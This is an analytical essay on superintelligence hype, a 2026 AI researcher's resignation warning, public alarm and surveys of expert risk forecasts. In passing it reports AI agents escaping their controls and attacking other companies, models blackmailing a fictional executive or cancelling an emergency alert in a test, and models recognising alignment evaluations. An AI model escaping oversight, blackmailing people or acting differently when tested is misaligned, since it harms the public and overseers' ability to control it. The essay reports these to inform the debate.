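The scoring makes his judgements easier to inspect, but they are still judgements, and 14 texts over eight years is a small sample for identifying a trend. He sensibly treats the scores as a guide to closer reading and makes no claim about how the texts affect readers. The method also can't separate exaggeration from accurate optimism. For example, someone who correctly predicted in 2020 that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems would have scored as a believer in the doctrine.

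### Whether the companies mean it

A simpler explanation is that companies talk about superintelligence because they expect to build it. Altman was writing about superhuman machines before OpenAI existed, and Sutskever left one of the most prominent jobs in the field to work only on superintelligence. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, much more than publicity alone would have cost. But the same computers can also select advertisements and run ordinary chatbots, which weakens the spending as evidence that Meta expects to build superintelligence.

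Results from 2026 make the expectation much more reasonable than it was. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best system did work as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2.

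These systems still don't meet Bostrom's definition. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on most of those projects. That November, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. A superintelligence by Bostrom's definition would do better than Epoch's best researcher on nearly all of those tasks.

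Sincerity therefore accounts well for the word's use by Safe Superintelligence and in Wang's warning, both of which concern a machine that does not yet exist, but it can't justify the executive order, which applies the word to every AI system in use today. Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence was "in sight" looks less far-fetched now than it did in July 2025. It was still hype when he made it, because his only evidence was that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, and he did not say what they had improved or by how much.

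## The resignation post of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. In the posts, which reached an enormous audience, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He used "superintelligence" in its older sense, three weeks before President Trump's order extended the word to cover spam filters.

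His most repeated line was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleagues could confirm from their own knowledge that those people believed this, but not that AI would do it. People often confused the two claims in the argument that followed.

Coxon's case was also narrower than most summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would "cut corners".

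### The audience and the replies

*'Gambling with our lives': former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, gave an overnight audience of more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can account for several. The first post had 169 million views by 15 September, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*.

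Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for that post. He reports about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research Lichtenberg's article, so its numbers need a second source. Several outlets confirm Coxon's count, but the two older counts are less certain. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), gives almost the same figures but links to Lichtenberg's article, so they may have come from there. Even if both older counts were off by half, Coxon's post would still have drawn far more views.

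By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones and, in a part of his thread reproduced by The Code, that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), he had already left for METR.

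The claim changed as it spread. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years away. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". The computer scientist Cal Newport, who found these replies more shocking than the resignation, headed his response with the claim that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people, which recast the employees' fear about their own work as a threat.

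### Politicians who were already moving

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Their proposals ranged from a special session of Congress to a compulsory "kill switch" in every AI system.

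One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

Some of the political response that Lichtenberg presents as immediate had begun before Coxon posted. A few hours before the post, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on efforts in the United States and Britain to ban the technology. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, and Coxon posted when it was already 9 September in London.

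On 11 September more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The campaign group ControlAI published their letter. Gathering so many signatures across parties probably took longer than three days. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament also invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK*).

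The post therefore drew attention to proposals others had already written. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced systems. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

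### The campaign before the post

Advocates had spent the previous year trying to reach the public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They share Bostrom's fear of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and argue that developers can't choose those goals precisely, because they train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece. They want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The book was an instant bestseller. A post of the same name marking the book's first anniversary (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

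This was a change for MIRI. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the problem. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that when he later asked MIRI why he should recommend it for a grant over better-connected groups, MIRI offered "moral clarity". The book's title is clear, but it does not allow for the other 90 per cent in an estimate like Hubinger's.

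Other groups paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen online creators. During the programme, they had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

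One creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about Anthropic's experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. It did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", then reached 10 million views. The new word had some basis, because in a still more contrived version of the test some models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. But Spartz made the title more frightening without adding any evidence about how real systems behave.

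The AI industry paid for a campaign of its own. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump call the safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, enough to fund the Future of Life Institute's media projects for over eighty years, although election spending and online videos serve different purposes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Anthropic has also spent on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

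The industry's complaint was partly about physical safety. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and an account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the attack on inflammatory language. We can infer little about most readers from one attacker, but people who say that everyone will die have good reason to reject violence explicitly.

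There is no good evidence that any of these groups planned Coxon's posts, though he did prepare the press. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and that three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Preparing the press is normal in a public resignation, and it doesn't explain an audience 28 times the size of Leike's.

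### Four explanations for the reach

The table compares the conditions behind four warnings from AI company staff. One is a July 2026 letter that asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counted more than 1,100 signatures on it, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported more than 1,300.

| Warning | Senior staff still at the companies agreed | Majority opposed to data centres | AI had recently escaped from tests | Views |
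|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | In part | No | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | None known | Just forming | No | About 1 million |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No comparable count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million |

paddo thinks the endorsements made the difference, because Anthropic's own alignment lead had turned one man's claim into something like a disclosure. He says earlier resignations met silence from the companies. That isn't quite right, since Altman replied in 2024 that Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". But Altman was agreeing that the company should work harder on safety, and Hubinger was agreeing that its product might kill everyone.

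The July letter is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but it caused far less alarm, so senior agreement was evidently not enough when the request was about "pacing". X could test the explanation with its hourly view records. If most of the views came before Hubinger replied, or if the rate didn't rise afterwards, his endorsement can't have been the main cause.

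Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. He cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans rejected building them rapidly and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs and power bills before extinction became a mainstream topic. People who already distrust a company are more willing to believe the worst of it. But opinion had turned by March, so this anger better explains why politicians in both parties found it safe to respond than why the alarm came in September. Researchers could check whether Coxon's post drew more interest in districts that were fighting a data centre than in similar districts that were not.

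Lichtenberg's other explanation is a cascade that began more or less by chance, perhaps because X's software happened to show the post to the right accounts early on. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people chose among unknown songs. They divided most of the participants into eight groups, each able to see only its own download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups, though the best songs rarely did badly. Coxon's post could likewise have been good enough to succeed but also lucky.

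The repost counts fit this idea. Sharma's post got about five reposts per thousand views in its first two days, while Coxon's had about one per thousand by mid-September. People who saw Coxon's post were less likely to repost it, so something other than readers' enthusiasm probably helped to spread it, such as press coverage or X's recommendations. But a post that travels far beyond its author's followers will always reach more people who don't care about the subject. Nobody can rerun that September, so the nearest test would be to measure how much reach varied among many similar warnings from the following months.

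AI itself had also changed. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents inside OpenAI began escaping their controls in May, reached the internet and were attacking other companies by July. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week apart, and both paused some of their testing. In late August, METR's investigation showed that the OpenAI incident was worse than the company had first implied. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

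These events clearly affected the insiders. Marks wrote that models had "hacked their way out" of secure tests although nobody had asked them to, and Coxon mentioned the same incidents to Axios. Their effect on the millions who saw the post is less certain. A survey could have asked alarmed readers if they had heard of the Hugging Face attack. If few had, the summer's events influenced readers indirectly, by persuading employees to speak.

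That indirect route seems the most likely explanation. The escapes gave employees a reason to speak, their agreement made Coxon hard to dismiss, and a public already annoyed with AI companies was ready to listen. The same was largely true of the July letter, except that METR's findings came later. The rest of the difference probably comes from blunter wording, a single person giving up a job, and luck.

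### Marketing or alarm

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares, and investors were discussing a valuation near $2 trillion. The timing revived the 2023 charge that such warnings are advertisements. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, acknowledged that the fear long predated the share sale but noted that the public was again hearing it was especially urgent just as the companies prepared to sell. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that in October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" before the offering.

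The charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he might gain if the whole industry came to seem more powerful, but he had just publicly called OpenAI irresponsible. The charge doesn't fit Hubinger much better. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, but its head of alignment science had announced that the company had no plan for its hardest safety problem. The company's official statement, that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, was much more like ordinary marketing.

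Amodei's response is easier to read as either sincere or self-interested. On 12 September he published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei's essay ruled out halting training. Agreeing about the danger while continuing to build made Anthropic look honest without giving up much in the short term. He may also have meant it, since he had told Axios the year before there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

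Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17 per cent on the first day. The rise doesn't show how the warnings affected investors, who may have bought because of them, despite them or without thinking about them.

The people involved could all be sincere and still be wrong, and their agreement was not independent. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company attracts people who share that concern. Hubinger had worked at MIRI.

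Some critics targeted Coxon himself. The political analyst Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", which misstates his time at Anthropic and omits his years at OpenAI. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon had been breathing the factory's fumes. Forlini (2026) made the more practical complaint that Coxon had not told the public what to do. He had mentioned the temporary ban, but without explaining how it would work.

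Two of Coxon's claims can be tested. He told Axios that models routinely know when they are being tested. In a British government test reported in December, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. He also wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so "anything" is still an exaggeration. He was right about where capabilities were heading, but neither result shows that such systems will kill people.

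### What "10 per cent" means

Researchers call an estimate like Hubinger's a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something with no precedent, but to outsiders it sounds like a safety record. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

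If one flight in ten crashed, an airline could count the wrecks, and the crash rate would stay near 10 per cent until somebody changed the aircraft. Hubinger has no comparable disasters to count, but a researcher might reach 10 per cent by multiplying a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is as hard to control as Yudkowsky thinks by a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it is, and treating the danger as negligible otherwise. If researchers found out which case was true, the estimate would jump to 50 per cent or fall almost to zero.

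This makes the number less precise, but it shouldn't comfort anyone. A passenger who has to fly today isn't any safer if the 10 per cent comes from ignorance. Ignorance does give people a better reason to wait, if research during the delay would tell them which case they are in. The public also has a complaint that an airline passenger doesn't, because nobody can opt out of the risk.

The numbers are also uncertain because they may depend on how the question is worded. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5 per cent for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 per cent when the question specified that people had lost control of AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so some of the gap may be chance, but the more vivid description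 may also have raised the estimate.

People also quote figures for different events side by side. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for extinction near Amodei's 25 per cent for anything going very badly. Benthall objects that a risk needs a definite hazard and that "AI" is too vague to be one. An epidemic designed with AI's help and a system that resists being switched off would need different defences, and a single p(doom) doesn't show how much of the danger comes from each. Hubinger's estimate is useful evidence of how worried an informed person is, but a legislator deciding what to regulate would learn more from a separate estimate for each danger, with the reasons behind it.

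### Trump's changing remarks

Trump first responded by dismissing the danger. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The following week he told the United Nations General Assembly that he was renaming the technology, according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026). He signed the renaming order on 29 September.

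On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. This is a clear change from "hoax", but it is hard to say how much Coxon contributed, because the summer's hacks, the elections and the companies' own requests for rules also pushed him that way.

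His policy changed less than his description of the danger did. He still treated AI mainly as a race, and the commitments his administration obtained from companies were voluntary. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

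## What surveys, experiments and media studies show

The 169 million views of Coxon's post measure how often it appeared on a screen, not how many people believed it or whether any politician acted differently because of it. Researchers have measured parts of this process separately, by counting what newspapers print, repeating a poll question over several years, or randomly varying a question's wording. Only random variation can show that the wording caused a difference, and these experiments have mostly measured answers that people gave a few minutes later.

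### What newspapers printed

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people per paragraph to judge whether it was optimistic or pessimistic about AI and mark any specific hopes and fears. Articles about AI became much more common after 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

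The share of AI articles raising the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled, but it had been small to begin with. The readers marked this fear only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than three of every hundred paragraphs. That count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one reader in three chose it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

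The newspaper's own keywords most closely tied to AI also changed. They included "nanotechnology" and "longevity" from 2000 to 2004, and "doomsday" from 2010 to 2015.

These are correlations, and Fast and Horvitz say that the cause of the rise after 2009 is unclear. The rise followed both a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers that Horvitz had helped to lead. To look beyond one newspaper, they trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where the fear also became more common. Musk's and Hawking's warnings in 2014 could have influenced both the newspaper and Reddit's users, so the newspaper's coverage may not have caused the rise on Reddit.

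Companies heavily influenced what counted as AI news. In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that nearly 60 per cent of articles in six British news outlets over eight months were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. The factsheet with the full results, *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that more of the sources came from industry than from any other group, and that journalists often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. Most of the hype that reached British readers in 2018 was therefore probably hopeful, though the study doesn't show whether they believed it.

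Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cover the period around ChatGPT's release. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, about half in 2021 and the rest in 2023. A program grouped words that people use in similar contexts, and the researchers named each group. Existential risk was one of many topics, alongside surgery, customer service and robot vacuum cleaners.

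On Twitter, the words closest to that topic included "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia". This fits Gebru and Torres's view that the hope of paradise and the fear of apocalypse are parts of one belief. But the grouping shows only that the words turn up in similar sentences, and a critic who mocked both ideas would also use them together. In the newspapers, "doomsday" was grouped with autonomous weapons and campaigns to stop them. Such weapons are a different danger from a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

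Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning might backfire. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, people may repeat only the first half, which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping, had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is well placed to know, but he was also needling an opponent, and one founder's recollection can't show how often this happens. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure whether the way people describe AI changes its development.

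Strong language can also put people off. One of the professionals they interviewed said that at words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

### Worry and priority

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and then changed little, at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

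GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out during the eight months of that rise, so the poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products. The question was also about daily life, and people may be concerned about AI because of a job or a child's homework.

Other pollsters have asked about extinction directly. Monmouth University found that 44 per cent of Americans in 2015 and 55 per cent in January 2023 were worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence, so much of this worry predates the open letters of 2023. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 43 per cent in mid-2025. Monmouth's and YouGov's figures aren't comparable because their questions differ, but neither Pew's series nor YouGov's shows alarm growing steadily after 2023. All these results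 are from before September 2026, so they can't be used to measure the effect of Coxon's post.

People can worry about a danger and still think others matter more. Soon after the extinction statement came out, the research group Rethink Priorities showed it to a sample of Americans, and about six in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the group asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4 per cent chose AI, and around 40 per cent chose nuclear war. The Seismic Foundation likewise found existential risk at the bottom of people's concerns about AI.

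These answers are compatible because people could express one concern without giving up another, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A politician who reads that most voters support action on extinction risk should also ask which issues those voters would rank below it.

### How wording changes experts' forecasts

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but their forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions to see how much the version affected the answers.

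| What the researchers had to estimate | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an even chance that machines beat people at every task | 17 years, when asked for a date | 34 years, when asked for a probability |
| Year with an even chance of full automation | 2047, for every task | 2116, for every occupation |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe | 5%, from AI advances in general | 10%, from people's inability to control AI |

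The first row shows the clearest effect of wording. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of the same event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. One half put the event twice as far away as the other.

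The gap of 69 years in the second row is larger but harder to interpret. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. But the questions differed in other ways too. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no disaster would interrupt science. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

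The third row has the same medians as the 2022 survey, but far more people answered in 2023. One version received 1,321 answers, with an average of 16.2 per cent, and the other received 661, with an average of 19.4 per cent. A difference of that size would rarely arise by chance in groups so large. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people prefer round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

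The survey can still show how expectations change. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for when machines will beat people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. That is less than the 17-year gap between the two versions of the question, but both surveys used both versions, so the change came from researchers expecting such machines sooner, not from the wording.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that headlines in January 2024 repeated variations of one claim, that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question had also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people would survive. The press was less interested in the survey's findings that 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and that 55 per cent thought the public's concerns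 about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replied that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the figure, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question and may have meant little more than "unlikely" by "5 per cent".

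Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite other researchers who asked college graduates for this chance and got a median answer of 5 per cent. When the researchers gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead, the median was one in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and would probably shift less, but 5 per cent still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

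They have predicted at least one important achievement too late. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about three years after that forecast.

### Four months of argument

Experts might give better answers if they had time, people to argue with and an incentive to be accurate. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts to each other and could earn money for persuading others.

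The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 and 1 per cent, and few participants changed their minds. The two groups differed most about AI. Specialists in that field gave it a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, while the superforecasters gave it 0.38 per cent.

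Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody can soon check their answers and embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

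That may be right, but careful reasoners could also have failed to converge. An argument should change a person's mind only if it is new or better than expected, and many participants had already heard the main ones. Some complained about the format, in which they left written comments on dozens of questions and often waited days for a reply. This kind of discussion hardly changed long-range beliefs in the tournament, but other kinds might.

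The sample of specialists was also skewed. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the specialists dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

By mid-2025, some of the short-term questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

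| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. One participant recalled that many superforecasters had seen the recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. If so, good forecasters had learned from decades of exaggerated promises to discount signs of progress, and they did so even when the progress was real.

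Expecting rapid change did not always make forecasts more accurate, though. The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Across the 38 questions that had answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

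Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks such as extinction, so the AI results don't settle which group is right about 2100. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will agree by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

### Why experts still disagree

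In spring 2023 the same institute ran a smaller experiment with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were still far apart after weeks of discussion, but when the question covered the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, their medians were about 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful. *AI 2027* differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on the same point, which readers who hear only "doomers" and "sceptics" would probably miss.

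A later panel of experts gives some support to this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed slowly. The report defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' estimates were about five times as high if progress was rapid. The sceptics and the worried group had differed by a factor of more than 150, so speed can't explain the whole disagreement, even allowing for the different definitions. They must also disagree about what a very capable machine would do and whether people could stop it.

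Summaries of these surveys can also mislead. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and produces better software than any human engineer could. A reader who looked up the full report objected that the summary misdescribed what the experts' answers meant.

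The panel's most useful feature is that researchers can question the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round in April and May 2026 that revisited the rapid scenario. Repeating such questions regularly could show whether experts' beliefs change after a new model, a widely read forecast or a resignation. If several of these events happen in the same month, researchers will have the same difficulty as Pew in separating their effects.

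### The missing evidence about policy

Some of the best evidence about politicians comes from an experiment that did not concern extinction. The policy scholars Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI, randomly assigning them to receive a story, expert information or a plainer message. Legislators engaged more with the stories than with the plainer message, but about as much with the expert information as with the stories. Presentation had a real effect on lawmakers' engagement, but the action measured was very small, since opening a link did not commit them to anything.

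Researchers know much less about what happens between that click and a vote. They could send legislators' offices different briefings about the same bill, one on extinction and one on fraud or jobs, and track which amendments each office proposed. They could also compare how committees divided their time before and after a famous warning. This comparison would be easier, but warnings often follow real events. Any extra hearings in September 2026, for example, might have resulted from Coxon's post or the summer's hacks.
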